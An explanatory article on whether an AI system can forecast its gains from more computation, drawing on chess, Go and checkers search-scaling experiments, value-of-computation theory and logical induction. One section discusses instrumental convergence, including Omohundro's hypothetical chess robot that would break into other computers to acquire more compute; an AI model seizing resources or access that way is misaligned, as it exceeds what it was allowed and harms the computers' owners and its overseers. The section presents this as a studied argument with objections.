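# Can an AI system forecast its own gains from more computation before acquiring it?

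## What does it mean to forecast the gain from more computation?

Forecasting the gain from more computation means estimating how much better a system will perform with extra computation before that computation is available. Engineers use "compute" for the amount of calculation a system uses, which they count in arithmetic operations, board positions, tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) or processor time. A company that buys hardware makes such a forecast, at least implicitly. An overseer, meaning a developer, evaluator or regulator, makes one when judging what a system could do on a larger machine, and an artificial agent would make one when deciding whether more hardware was worth acquiring. Most of the evidence on how well anyone can make these forecasts comes from game-playing programs. Games have clear winners, a computer can play thousands of them overnight,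 and researchers have measured how playing strength changes with search and hardware for more than forty years.

If a chess program could move to a machine ten times as fast, the program, its developers or an outsider might predict only that it will play better there. That prediction doesn't help anyone decide whether the machine is worth its price. They might instead predict the size of the improvement, such as a gain of 250 rating points or a score of 80 per cent in a match against the program on its old machine. Or they might name something the program cannot do now but will be able to do then, such as finding a particular winning move. A forecaster can correctly predict that the program will improve but be badly wrong about how much, or can predict the size of the gain without knowing which new abilities will come with it.

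### From compute to moves

The possible continuations of a game form a tree. The current position is the root, and each legal move is a branch to a new position. One move by one player is a ply, so a program that looks at its own move, the reply and its next move searches three plies deep. Chess programs can rarely search to the end of the game, so they stop at some depth and apply an evaluation function, a formula that turns a position into a number based on the pieces left, king safety and so on. Minimax then works backwards from those numbers, taking the highest value where the program is to move and the lowest where the opponent is to move, assuming the opponent will pick the strongest reply.

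Alpha-beta pruning gives the same answer as a full search with less work. Suppose the program has established that move A guarantees a value of 3. It then considers move B, and the first reply it examines limits B's value to at most 2. The other replies can't raise that limit, so the program drops B and goes on to the next move.

According to Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, a typical chess position has between 30 and 40 legal moves, so each further ply of plain minimax multiplies the work by that much. Alpha-beta at its best, when the program examines the strongest moves first, reduces the multiplier to about its square root, roughly 6. Modern programs get it below 2 by searching unpromising moves less deeply, at some risk of overlooking a good one.

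Game-playing programs usually search to depth one, then two, then three, until time runs out, so a faster machine lets them search deeper. If each extra ply of depth multiplies the work by b, a machine ten times as fast adds log 10 / log b plies. That is about 0.65 of a ply for b = 35, 1.3 for b = 6 and 3.3 for b = 2, so a program with b = 2 gains about five times as much depth as one with b = 35.

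Forecasting how much playing strength extra search depth will add requires a measured rate of gain. Researchers often measure it through self-play, in which copies of one program that differ only in the compute they use play a match. Regan recounts that in an early experiment of this kind, Ken Thompson's chess machine Belle gained about 200 rating points per ply at shallow depths, though a follow-up found smaller gains beyond the seventh ply. At the shallow-depth rate, 1.3 extra plies would add roughly 250 points.

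New abilities are harder to forecast than ratings. In the late 1970s Ivan Bratko and Daniel Kopec devised a test of twenty-four chess positions for humans and machines, and they judged number 22 the hardest. Regan found that Stockfish 8, a strong open-source program, settles on the key move only when its search reaches depth 26, which took less than twenty seconds on an eight-year-old PC. With a little less time per move, it would play a different move. A forecast could predict a faster machine's rating exactly without showing whether the machine would find the key move.

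Go resisted this whole approach. From 2006 its programmers turned to Monte Carlo tree search, which Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, describes as a shock to researchers brought up on minimax: the method samples the tree, deliberately missing moves, and yet it worked much better in Go. *Proof Number Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2023) sets out its four steps:

1. Selection: the program walks down the part of the tree it has already built. A common rule picks the move with the highest v + C√(ln N / n), where v is the move's average result so far, n the number of visits to it, N the number of visits to its parent position, and C a constant. Good results raise the score, and so does neglect.
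2. Expansion: it adds a new position at the bottom.
3. Play-out: from there it plays a quick game against itself to the end.
4. Backpropagation: it carries the result back up the path, so that every position's value is the average of all the play-outs that passed through it.

Here a machine ten times as fast can run ten times as many play-outs in the same time, but this does not translate into a fixed number of extra plies. If the play-outs were independent samples, the random error in each average would shrink by a factor of about 3.2 (the square root of ten). The extra play-outs would not correct a bias in how the play-outs choose their moves.

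DeepMind's program AlphaZero uses a neural network to guide this kind of search. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the network takes in a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. The probabilities steer the search towards plausible moves, and the estimate replaces the play-out. AlphaZero won its match against Stockfish while examining 80 thousand chess positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. Counting positions is a poor way to compare compute across designs, because evaluating a position with a large network takes far more arithmetic than using a handcrafted formula.

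### Training compute and run-time compute

"More compute" can mean more training compute or more run-time compute. Training compute is used to make a system, while run-time compute (also called test-time or inference compute) is used when the system chooses a move or works on a task. To train AlphaZero, Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's neural-network chips to generate games of self-play and another 64, of a later generation, to adjust the network. In its matches, AlphaZero ran on a single machine with four chips and had one minute per move.

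Developers could use a machine ten times as fast to search more positions per move with the same network, or to train a better network and leave the search unchanged. Each use needs its own forecast and has its own curve, although *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) showed that the two kinds of compute can partly substitute for each other in the board game Hex. Forecasts for a classical chess engine usually concern only run-time compute. Anyone who predicts that a learning program will gain 200 points from ten times the compute has to specify whether they mean training or run-time compute.

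### The rating scale

Chess ratings use the Elo scale, which gives meaning only to differences. If one player's rating exceeds another's by d points, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

with a win worth one point and a draw half a point. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 0.64, 200 points gives 0.76, and 400 points gives 0.91. AlphaZero's match against Stockfish is a handy illustration: 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses make 64 points out of 100, a difference of 100 Elo. Silver and colleagues caution that frequent draws at the top level compress the scale in chess, so the same 100 points may hide a bigger gap in skill than they would in Go.

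The formula has an equivalent version, the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player a positive strength γ and sets

probability that A beats B = γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B).

If we set γ = 10^(R/400), where R is the rating, and divide the numerator and denominator by γ_A, we recover the Elo formula. A difference of 400 rating points therefore means a tenfold difference in strength, and doubling strength adds about 120 points.

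Jones relays a toy model in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has compute, and the highest number wins. A player with two draws wins two thirds of its games against a player with one, because each of the three numbers is equally likely to be the highest. These win rates follow the Bradley–Terry formula with strength equal to compute. Jones's Hex programs behaved much like this. A program with twice its opponent's compute won roughly two thirds of the games, though Jones says the match with the toy model may be a coincidence.

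Any forecast in Elo points relies on Elo's assumption that strength is transitive, so that if A beats B and B beats C, A will beat C by a larger margin. The assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors, where the ratings would be worthless. In other games it may hold only roughly, and a program that gains points against a slower copy of itself may gain fewer against other opponents.

### Smooth, diminishing and discontinuous returns

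Suppose three programs, A, B and C, each play at five levels of run-time compute. The ratings are invented.

| Positions per move (millions) | A | A's gain per added million | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2000 | – | 2000 | 2000 |
| 2 | 2100 | 100 | 2100 | 2020 |
| 4 | 2200 | 50 | 2160 | 2040 |
| 8 | 2300 | 25 | 2195 | 2400 |
| 16 | 2400 | 12.5 | 2215 | 2420 |

Returns are smooth when each new measurement is close to what the earlier ones would predict, as with both A and B. Returns diminish when each equal step adds less than the one before, as with B, whose doublings add 100, 60, 35 and then 20 points. B's curve is therefore both smooth and diminishing, and such a curve is still good for forecasting.

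C has discontinuous returns, or a jump. Anyone who knew its first three ratings would predict a rating of 2060 at eight million positions, and a score of 53 per cent against the four-million version. It would actually score 89 per cent.

Whether A's returns diminish depends on the step used to measure them. Each doubling of compute adds 100 points, so returns per doubling are constant. The gain per added million positions halves from row to row, as the middle column shows. The ratings follow R = 2000 + 100 log₂ C, where C is compute in millions of positions. The slope of that curve is about 144/C, so it falls from about 144 points per million at the start to 9 at the end. A claim that search has diminishing returns is therefore incomplete unless the step is specified, whether it is a fixed addition, a doubling or a ply. An extra ply is like a doubling because it multiplies the work.

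### Why an agent would want the forecast

Much of the interest in this question comes from Omohundro's (2007) argument, in *The Basic AI Drives*, that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to acquire resources and use them efficiently unless something explicitly counteracted the tendency. The stock example is a chess robot whose only goal is to win games against good players (Omohundro, 2013, *Rational agents have universal drives*). More computation would improve its play, so it would try to get more, if necessary by breaking into other computers.

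How hard the robot would try to get more computation depends on how much its play improves with it. If the robot has program A's ratings and its opponents are rated 2000, going from one million positions to two raises its expected score from 50 to 64 per cent. Going from eight million to sixteen raises it from 85 to 91 per cent, for eight times as much added compute. Even A's returns therefore diminish per doubling when measured in games won, which is the robot's only goal. Under Omohundro's "resource balance principle", a rational system spreads its resources so that one more unit would add the same expected utility in any use. Past some point, the next unit would do more good in another use than in computation.

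The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with a wide range of final goals would pursue the same intermediate ones, including resources and better cognition. An agent may still prefer less intelligence if acquiring or running it takes too many resources. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a rock, settles there permanently and digests part of its own brain. But if resources keep getting easier to acquire, acquisition could continue indefinitely "even if it were subject to steeply declining returns". Diminishing returns alone therefore do not remove the motive, which depends on whether the expected return justifies the effort. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats a related return, from reinvesting computing power and better algorithms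 in making better minds, as the key issue in whether AI could improve itself explosively.

Later writers have tried to make the thesis more precise. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, model it mathematically because the original arguments were mostly philosophical. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a core of it for agents that maximise expected utility, but finds that in many situations one cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that a resource can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it, let alone doing whatever it takes to get it. For example, money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank to get it.

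That objection is strong against predictions of catastrophe but weaker against the narrower point here. An agent with scruples or a budget still has to estimate what more compute would do for it before deciding whether to ask for any, and it can act only on that estimate. An agent and an overseer who both had program C's first three ratings would each expect 20 points from the next doubling. Based on that forecast, the agent might sensibly turn the hardware down, and the overseer might sensibly let the purchase go ahead.

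## Can an agent know that a calculation will help before doing it?

A chess player deciding whether to think for another minute can't know in advance what they will find. But they can judge whether the minute is worth the time by considering what they might find and which move they would make in each case. Decision theorists have formalized this judgement, and the same calculation applies to an agent considering a faster machine.

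### The value of computation

*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) starts its history with Howard's 1966 information value theory, which measures the value of a piece of information by how much it improves a decision. Matheson extended the idea from information to calculation in 1968. That same year, the mathematician I. J. Good independently proposed using the value of calculation to control search in chess. Good later used the term "type II rationality" to describe agents that choose optimally what to calculate before they act.

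Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned these ideas into a general theory in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991), metareasoning being reasoning about what to reason about. In their definition, as *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives it, the value of computation is the expected improvement in a decision from performing a calculation and continuing optimally, minus the cost of the calculations. For an agent that will perform one calculation c and then act, this comes to

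value of c = E[max μ after c] − max μ now − cost of c.

Here μ is the estimated worth of a move, "max" picks the move with the highest estimate, and E averages over the possible results of c, weighted by their probabilities. If no calculation has a positive value, the agent should stop calculating and play.

Suppose move A has an expected score of 0.50. The agent estimates move B at 0.45 and knows that a deeper search will revise this estimate to either 0.65 or 0.25, with equal chance. Without the search, it plays A and expects 0.50. With the search, it will play B for 0.65 half the time and A for 0.50 the other half, which averages 0.575. The search is therefore worth 0.075 before accounting for the computation it uses.

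The average of B's two possible estimates is still 0.45, so the agent doesn't expect the search to raise its estimate of B. If it did, it should raise the estimate now. The whole gain comes from being able to switch to B if the search gives the higher estimate and ignore B if it gives the lower one.

Now suppose the search could only revise B to 0.49 or 0.41. The agent would play A either way, so the search is worth nothing, even though it would give a more accurate estimate of B. A forecast of the gain from more compute therefore has to address whether it would improve the agent's decisions.

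The same reasoning limits how much calculation can add. Suppose A is a certain draw, worth 0.50, and B is either a win or a loss with perfect play, with a 0.45 probability of being a win. An agent with unlimited computation would play B only when it wins, so its expected score would be 0.45 × 1 + 0.55 × 0.50 = 0.725. This is 0.225 more than it would get by always playing A, so no amount of calculation can add more than 0.225 to this decision. Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy's expected number of calculations can't exceed this limit divided by the amount each calculation subtracts from the score. If each subtracts 0.001, the average is at most 225.

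On a particular occasion, the number of calculations can be much higher. In one example, an agent tests an uncertain option by simulation, and the successes and failures keep cancelling out, so the agent has as much reason to continue as it did at the start. The probability of such a run falls exponentially with its length, but there is no fixed limit on how long it can be. Even an agent that calculates optimally can therefore put more computation into a decision than the decision was worth.

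### What one step ahead misses

To work out fully how much a calculation will help, an agent has to consider every sequence of further calculations, which is usually far too much work. A common shortcut is to treat the next step as if it were the last, but this can miss gains.

Suppose A is still worth 0.50, but B starts at 0.30 and each step of search moves it up or down by 0.15 with equal chance. After one step, B is at 0.45 or 0.15. The agent would play A in both cases, so one step is worth nothing. After two steps, B is at 0.60 with probability 1/4, at 0.30 with probability 1/2 and at zero with probability 1/4. The expected value is then 1/4 × 0.60 + 3/4 × 0.50 = 0.525, so two steps are worth 0.025, but an agent that looks only one step ahead will never take the first.

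An agent that looks two steps ahead can decide after the first whether to take the second. If the first step lowers B to 0.15, a second can't raise it above 0.30, so the agent should stop. With this rule, it takes 1.5 steps on average, and the two-step plan is worthwhile if the penalty per step is less than about 0.017. If the agent had to take both steps, the limit would be 0.0125.

Hay and colleagues prove that the shortcut can stop too early but never too late. Whenever one more step is worth taking by itself, the best policy also continues. An agent can therefore trust a positive one-step forecast, but not a forecast of zero. To be sure that stopping is right, it has to check that a single step would not be worth taking in any situation it could reach from here. The example fails that check, because once B reaches 0.45 the next step is worth 0.05.

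They also measured the loss in simulated choices among 25 options. The one-step policy's results levelled off because soon no single simulation could change its choice. A "blinkered" policy, which considers any number of further simulations but only of one option at a time, did significantly better than every other policy they tried. Someone who adds a little compute, sees no improvement and concludes that a lot more wouldn't help either makes the same mistake as the one-step policy.

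Even crude estimates of a calculation's value can help a program win games. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald call the single-step assumption "untenable in general", but they used it to build an Othello program. It soundly beat an alpha-beta search that used the same evaluation function, while examining significantly fewer positions.

Hay and colleagues got a similar result in Go. The usual selection rule in Monte Carlo tree search comes from the theory of slot machines, where every pull costs money and the player never has to stop and choose. But a play-out takes about the same computation whichever move it tests, and the program eventually has to make a real move. They modified the program Pachi to choose play-outs at the root of the tree by an upper bound on their value. When that bound fell below a threshold, the program moved and saved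 the unused play-outs for later turns.

On the small 9×9 board, with a nominal 10,000 play-outs per move, the modified version won 64 per cent of its games against the original method, a lead of about 100 rating points from using the same budget better. The advantage depended on the budget, because early stopping led to poor moves when there were few play-outs, and the play-outs it saved added little when there were very many. The researchers had to find the threshold by playing trial matches, since the theory doesn't specify its value.

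### Performance profiles

The worked examples assume that the agent knows how far a search might move its estimates. Real agents have to get that knowledge, usually from a record of past runs.

Dean and Boddy (1988) coined the term "anytime algorithms" in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* for methods that can be interrupted at any point and return a result whose usefulness depends on the time spent. A chess program that deepens its search ply by ply is an example, because it always has a best move from the last depth it completed. A performance profile plots the average quality of such a program's answers over many problems against running time.

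Suppose a program finds the best move in 600 of 1,000 practice positions after one second, 700 after two, 760 after four and 790 after eight. From this profile, the program can predict that going from four seconds to eight will raise its success rate by three percentage points, but not whether the extra time will help in the next position. The net gain of 30 could mean that 30 positions went from wrong to right and the rest stayed the same, or that 80 improved and 50 got worse.

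Shlomo Zilberstein, who developed the method in the 1990s, refined the forecast with conditional profiles, which account for the quality of the input as well as the time. A chess program could also use signs from the search itself. For example, if its preferred move has just changed, it might look up only past runs in which the same thing happened. Researchers have since trained language models to estimate whether sampling another answer is worth the extra computation.

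All such forecasts assume that new problems resemble the old ones. *Reflection and action under scarce resources* proposes that a system study its past problem-solving runs offline, "weighted by expected challenges". That weighting is also a forecast and may be wrong. From a profile built on quiet chess positions, a system could conclude that searching past depth 20 hardly ever changes the move. Stopping there would be a mistake in Bratko and Kopec's position 22, where Stockfish 8 settles on the key move only at depth 26, and the system may see nothing at depth 20 that distinguishes this position from the quiet ones.

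A profile also covers only the run times that someone has tried. For run-time compute, an agent can extend the profile by running for longer on its present machine, since ten minutes there achieves roughly what one minute would on a machine ten times as fast. The agent can therefore measure the faster machine's profile on a sample of problems before acquiring it. For training compute, the same method would require carrying out the large training run whose benefit the agent wanted to predict.

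### Expecting a win without foreseeing the moves

An agent without any such record may still have grounds for expecting more thought to help. Yudkowsky calls this state of mind "Vingean uncertainty", after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who planned a story about the first human with amplified intelligence but never managed to write it. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, argues that anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine, could play at least as well by making those moves. A weaker player therefore can't predict a stronger one's exact moves in any game too complicated for perfect play.

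The weaker player can still predict the result. *Vingean uncertainty*, on the discussion site LessWrong, illustrates this with an imaginary opponent, RandomBlue. In every position, you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to play each legal move, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. Your expectations about the next move are the same for both players, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to do much better against RandomBlue. A move you thought unlikely probably has a strength you missed if Deep Blue plays it, but is probably a blunder if RandomBlue does.

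Elo ratings likewise predict a score without predicting a single move.

A reader of the Arbital entry objects, correctly, that one could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by working through all its calculations on paper, though this would take an absurd amount of time. The principle therefore concerns forecasts that take less computation than the calculation itself, since only those are useful to an agent that hasn't yet acquired the compute.

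Deep Blue's programmers could be confident in its success partly because they knew that it searched for winning positions. A player can reason about itself in the same way. LessWrong's *Vingean reflection* describes a chess player that models its own thinking and would not spend another minute on a move if it expected its further thoughts to aim at losing. A player with this kind of self-knowledge can predict whether more thinking will help, but not how much.

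The problem becomes harder when an agent uses its extra compute to build a more capable successor or to rewrite itself. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares studied this case at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2015), an agent that could predict its smarter successor's actions in detail "would already be as smart as them". The agent has to reason abstractly instead, and Fallenstein and Soares argue that the standard framework of maximising expected utility fails to reflect this.

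"Vingean Reflection" reviews models in which the agent uses formal proofs. Such an agent might prove that every move its successor plays will meet a certain standard, without knowing the moves. The paper considers it unlikely that real agents will base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but describes this as the best formal model available. The model is limited for forecasting gains, because a proof that a successor will never play an illegal or losing move in some class of endgames could justify trusting it there and still leave its rating against strong opponents unknown.

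### Estimating an unfinished calculation

Ordinary probability theory cannot represent the uncertainty in these examples. The rules of chess already determine whether B wins, so a deeper search only works out what follows from things the agent knows, without adding any observations. Standard theory assumes that a reasoner has already worked out all of these consequences, which would make any calculation worthless to that reasoner.

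*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difficulty with the 87,653rd digit of π. If that digit is a 7, this is a logical truth and follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. By the laws of probability, a perfect reasoner must then be as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. A person who hasn't computed the digit would more sensibly give a 7 a probability of 10 per cent.

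Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. Each mathematical statement, including statements about what a program will output, has an imaginary share that pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner's probability for the statement is the price at which it will buy or sell that share. The reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no trader who uses an efficient strategy, and who can lose only a limited amount, can make unlimited profits from it over time. Such a trader could keep profiting from a reasoner that kept missing a simple pattern in the results of long calculations, so a logical inductor must learn the pattern, often long before it could finish the calculations. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm with this property exists.

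One of their theorems closely matches the rule that kept the expected estimate of B at 0.45 in the first worked example. In the long run, a logical inductor's current probability for a claim gets ever closer to the average of the probabilities it expects to hold later.

Satisfying the rule doesn't guarantee that thinking is worthwhile. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) shows this with a reasoner who expects to react insanely to the truth. In a chess version, move B has a 50 per cent chance of winning and otherwise loses, while move A is worth 0.40. The agent expects that further thought will make it certain B loses if B actually wins, and certain B wins if B actually loses. Its expected later estimate for B is still 0.50, as the rule requires. When those later estimates are put into the formula, thinking appears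 to raise the payoff from 0.50 to 0.70. In fact, the agent would play B only when B loses and A otherwise, for an average of 0.20.

The formula therefore also assumes that the later estimates are trustworthy. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a version of this for logical inductors. Roughly, if a logical inductor learns that it will later give a claim a probability above p, it already gives the claim at least p. A system that relies only on proofs can't have full trust of this kind. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, any sufficiently strong system that proves "if I prove a contradiction, it is true" is inconsistent.

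The algorithm is close to useless for forecasting, and Garrabrant and colleagues call it "ultimately impractical". It wastes resources, doesn't choose what to think about, and has guarantees that hold only in the long run. It would still qualify as a logical inductor if all its probabilities were set to zero on the 23rd day, so the guarantees don't help an agent that must decide that day whether to buy a computer. The theorems do show that an agent can coherently have good probabilities for its own unfinished calculations.

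### The cost of reasoning about reasoning

Deciding whether a calculation is worth doing itself requires a calculation. The agent could then ask whether that second calculation is worth doing, and so on without end. An agent that had to justify every calculation this way would never act.

An agent can avoid this problem by following a rule that takes little computation to apply, without examining the rule first. Russell and Wefald designed their Othello method for low overhead. *Learning to select computations* treats the choice of calculations as a separate decision problem, in which the states are the agent's beliefs and each calculation carries a penalty. An agent can learn a policy for such a problem in advance and spread the computation used for learning over thousands of later decisions, but it has no assurance that the policy is the best one for its current position.

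How much planning makes sense depends on how long each calculation takes. Hay and colleagues analyse a choice between an option of known worth and one whose success rate could be anything from 0 to 1. If each simulation lowers the final payoff by 0.001, the best policy never runs more than 247 of them. The number of steps needed to find that policy grows with the square of 1/0.001, which suggests something like a million steps to plan at most 247 simulations. That much planning would be sensible if a simulation took an hour, but absurd if it took a microsecond. The regress is therefore a serious problem for a program choosing its next play-out, but a small one for an agent choosing hardware, which can easily spend a few days measuring before a large purchase.

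### What undecidability rules out

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. It follows that no general method can determine, for every agent, whether more compute would ever help. For any program P, one can build a chess player that plays badly while running P in the background and starts to play well if P halts. More compute will eventually improve this player if and only if P halts, so a method that could determine whether more compute would ever help any given agent would also solve the halting problem.

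The argument covers all possible programs and unlimited compute, whereas a buyer wants to know about one program and a fixed amount. Whether a given engine will find a given move within ten times its present search is decidable by running the search, but that can take the full tenfold computation.

A general shortcut is impossible here too. Suppose a method could predict the result of any ten-hour calculation within a minute. Someone could then write a program that runs the method on its own code and does the opposite of the prediction. That program would finish well within ten hours, and the method would be wrong about it.

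Programs built to do the opposite of what is forecast are rare, and they don't prevent good forecasts of ordinary programs. A reasoner can assign sensible probabilities even in the awkward cases. Garrabrant and colleagues consider the claim "the reasoner will give this claim a probability below 80 per cent on day n". A logical inductor's probability for such claims approaches 80 per cent as n grows, so that no efficient trader can predict whether it will be above or below that figure.

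Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that a logical inductor learns to recognise any efficiently generated series of programs that all halt, however long each one takes to run. If the programs never halt, it learns to stop expecting them to halt within any computable time limit, even where no proof is available. They describe these programs as going into a "don't hold your breath" category, along with some that do eventually halt. Similarly, a forecaster who has watched a program's results stay flat through many doublings will usually be right to expect no gain from the next one, but will be wrong about the occasional program that was about to improve.

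## How much has deeper search been worth in chess, checkers and Othello?

Since the late 1970s, chess programmers have recorded how extra search affects their programs, so a forecaster has decades of past runs to work from. The earliest studies compared different programs. In 1978 Gillogly plotted playing strength against machine power on a logarithmic scale, and Newborn compared the number of positions various programs searched in three minutes with their tournament results. But a program that searches more than its rivals may also have a better evaluation function, and these comparisons, unlike self-play experiments, couldn't separate the two effects.

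### The early matches

Ken Thompson ran the first such experiment in 1982 with Belle, then the world computer chess champion. He limited copies of the program to depths from three to eight plies and played each copy against the one a ply shallower in 20-game matches. Each extra ply added 246 rating points on average, and the gain did not shrink as depth increased. Almost everyone had expected the benefit of extra search to taper off.

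Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, lists the experiments that followed:

| Year | Program | What differed between the players | Games per match | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Belle | depth, 3–8 plies | 20 | 246 per ply |
| 1983 | Belle | depth, 4–9 plies | 20 | 217 per ply |
| 1988 | TechMate | thinking time | 32 to 1,367 | 156 per doubling |
| 1990 | Hitech | depth, 4–9 plies | 16 | 195 per ply |
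| 1990 | Lotech | depth, 4–9 plies | 16 | 232 per ply |
| 1994 | Zugzwang | number of processors | 50 | 109 per doubling |
| 1996 | Phoenix | depth, 3–9 plies | 20 | 228 per ply |
| 1997 | The Turk | depth, 3–9 plies | 80 | about 200 per ply |

In the second Belle experiment, Condon and Thompson played every version against every other, for 300 games in all. The Hitech team did the same with 1,056 games, and included Lotech, a copy of Hitech with some of its chess knowledge removed. Mysliwietz doubled Zugzwang's speed nine times by adding processors, and saw no decline in the gain from each doubling.

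In the fixed-depth matches, a program searching one ply deeper than its opponent usually scored between 70 and 80 per cent, even at nine plies. The gains may have been smaller from about the sixth ply in the second Belle experiment and the Hitech matches, but The Turk's scores rose from that depth onwards.

### Why 20 games are too few

Heinz objected that none of these experiments had enough games to show whether the gain was constant or falling. If a player scores a fraction w of the points in n games, the standard error of that score is approximately

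s = √(w(1 − w) / n),

and the player's true expected score lies within about 1.96 standard errors of w with 95 per cent confidence. For a program that scores 15 points out of 20, the range is 56 to 94 per cent. In rating points, the deeper program could be ahead by as little as 40 or by nearly 480. With 80 games and the same percentage score, the range is still about 110 to 295 points. With 1,000 games it narrows to 167 to 217, and Heinz put the minimum for detecting diminishing returns at about 1,000 games a match.

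Several programs gave similar results, which makes an average gain of around 200 points per ply believable. These results don't show whether the ninth ply was worth as much as the fourth, and someone extending the curve to a tenth would need to know that.

"Fixed depth" was also ambiguous. In theory it means searching every line to the same length, but chess programs given a depth limit still cut unpromising lines short and follow forcing ones further, so two programs at depth nine may do very different amounts of work. The programs were all proprietary and several needed special hardware, so nobody else could easily repeat the matches.

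### The Fritz 6 experiment

Heinz's own experiment used Fritz 6, a leading commercial program that ran on ordinary PCs. In seven matches, Fritz played a copy of itself that searched one ply less. Fritz's publisher, ChessBase, added handicap matches to the program at Heinz's request. Both players otherwise had the same settings and amount of memory, and they played each opening twice with colours reversed. Heinz turned off the endgame databases, which list the correct result of every position with only a few pieces left.

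The first report, in May 2000, covered 14,650 of these games. Heinz later extended every match to 3,000 games, and Haworth gives the final results in *Self-Play*. The last column here shows the deeper player's wins divided by its losses.

| Depths (plies) | Wins | Draws | Losses | Rating gain | Wins per loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 v 5 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 159 | 4.2 |
| 7 v 6 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 169 | 5.6 |
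| 8 v 7 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 137 | 4.4 |
| 9 v 8 | 47.8% | 41.2% | 11.1% | 134 | 4.3 |
| 10 v 9 | 41.7% | 48.4% | 9.9% | 115 | 4.2 |
| 11 v 10 | 37.5% | 50.8% | 11.7% | 92 | 3.2 |
| 12 v 11 | 35.3% | 53.1% | 11.6% | 84 | 3.0 |

The gain per ply halved, from 169 points to 84. The deeper player won less often and drew more often as depth increased, while its losses stayed near 11 per cent.

Heinz claimed 95 per cent confidence that returns had diminished. Haworth showed in 2003 that this was too cautious. Heinz had compared the matches by checking whether their error ranges overlapped, but the errors of two independent matches partly cancel, so the standard error of the difference is √(s₁² + s₂²), not s₁ + s₂. Heinz had also treated two draws as a win and a loss, which overstates the variance. The variance per game is w(1 − w) − d/4, where w is the average score per game and d is the fraction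 of games drawn. Correcting for draws alone cuts the standard error by about a third in the match between 12 and 11 plies.

With both corrections, Haworth was more than 99.9 per cent confident that the deeper player's score fell from the 6-ply match to the 8-, 10- and 12-ply matches, and from the 7-ply match to the 9- and 11-ply matches. Scores in neighbouring matches were sometimes too close to tell apart. Haworth also asked how far the results depended on Fritz, and why the loss rate showed no trend. The data came from one program, but they were the first chess data that could support a claim about the shape of the curve.

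### How often a deeper search changes the move

In 1985 Newborn introduced a less demanding method that needs no games. A program searches a set of positions to increasing depths, and the experimenter counts how often its preferred move changes from one depth to the next. If the new choices are better, the frequency of changes should track the value of the extra ply. Newborn tried this with Belle on 447 positions, to 11 plies, and the results correlated closely with those of Thompson's matches.

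In 1997 Hyatt and Newborn searched 347 positions to 14 plies with the program Crafty. Between 9 and 14 plies, each extra ply produced a new best move about 15 to 17 per cent of the time, and this rate hardly declined with depth. Heinz repeated these "go deep" experiments with another program, DarkThought, and found a steady rate of about 15 per cent as far as 16 plies. Yet Fritz's gain per ply was falling at some of the same depths. Steenhuisen (2005) took Crafty to 20 plies and found that the chance of a new best move fell exponentially with depth, and fell faster in positions nearer the end of the game.

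A change of move is an imperfect measure of improvement because the new move may be no better than the old one. Switching between two moves that both draw, for example, adds nothing to a program's score. The rate of new moves could therefore stay at 15 per cent while their value shrank, which would reconcile the early go-deep results with Fritz's.

Returns also vary with the position and the program. Guid and Bratko (2007) ran Crafty, Rybka and Shredder on more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games. They found that the pattern of diminishing returns depended on how good the position was for the player to move and on the quality of the program's evaluation function. The stage of the game and the number of pieces left also had some influence.

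The value of deeper search should depend on the evaluation function. A program with a perfect one could choose the best move by looking one ply ahead, so a second ply would add nothing, while a program with a poor one needs search to find what its evaluation misses. Lotech's slightly larger gain per ply fits this, but with 16 games a match, the evidence is weak. Improving the evaluation function may therefore change how much the next machine will add.

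### Checkers and Othello

Researchers reported diminishing returns from deeper search in checkers before they did in chess. Jonathan Schaeffer, whose group built the checkers program Chinook, argued with Lu and other colleagues in *A Re-examination of Brute-Force Search* (1993) that searching deeper is eventually not worth the extra computation, and that checkers was close to that point. They described their evidence as anecdotal.

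The group's matches between versions of Chinook also seemed to show smaller gains at greater depths, but the checkers programmer Martin Fierz found the samples too small. Each match had 40 games, which left an error of 5 or 6 percentage points in the score (Fierz, 2003, *In chess we will reach diminishing returns just like in Checckers 1994*). He then ran much longer matches with another checkers program and found the same decline, this time with statistical significance.

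Fierz suspected that the decline came largely from the endgame databases. Captures are compulsory in checkers, so the pieces disappear quickly and the search soon reaches positions that the databases cover. After perhaps the first 10 to 20 moves, the program can no longer make a losing mistake. With deeper search, this happens earlier, so the better player has fewer moves in which to gain an advantage.

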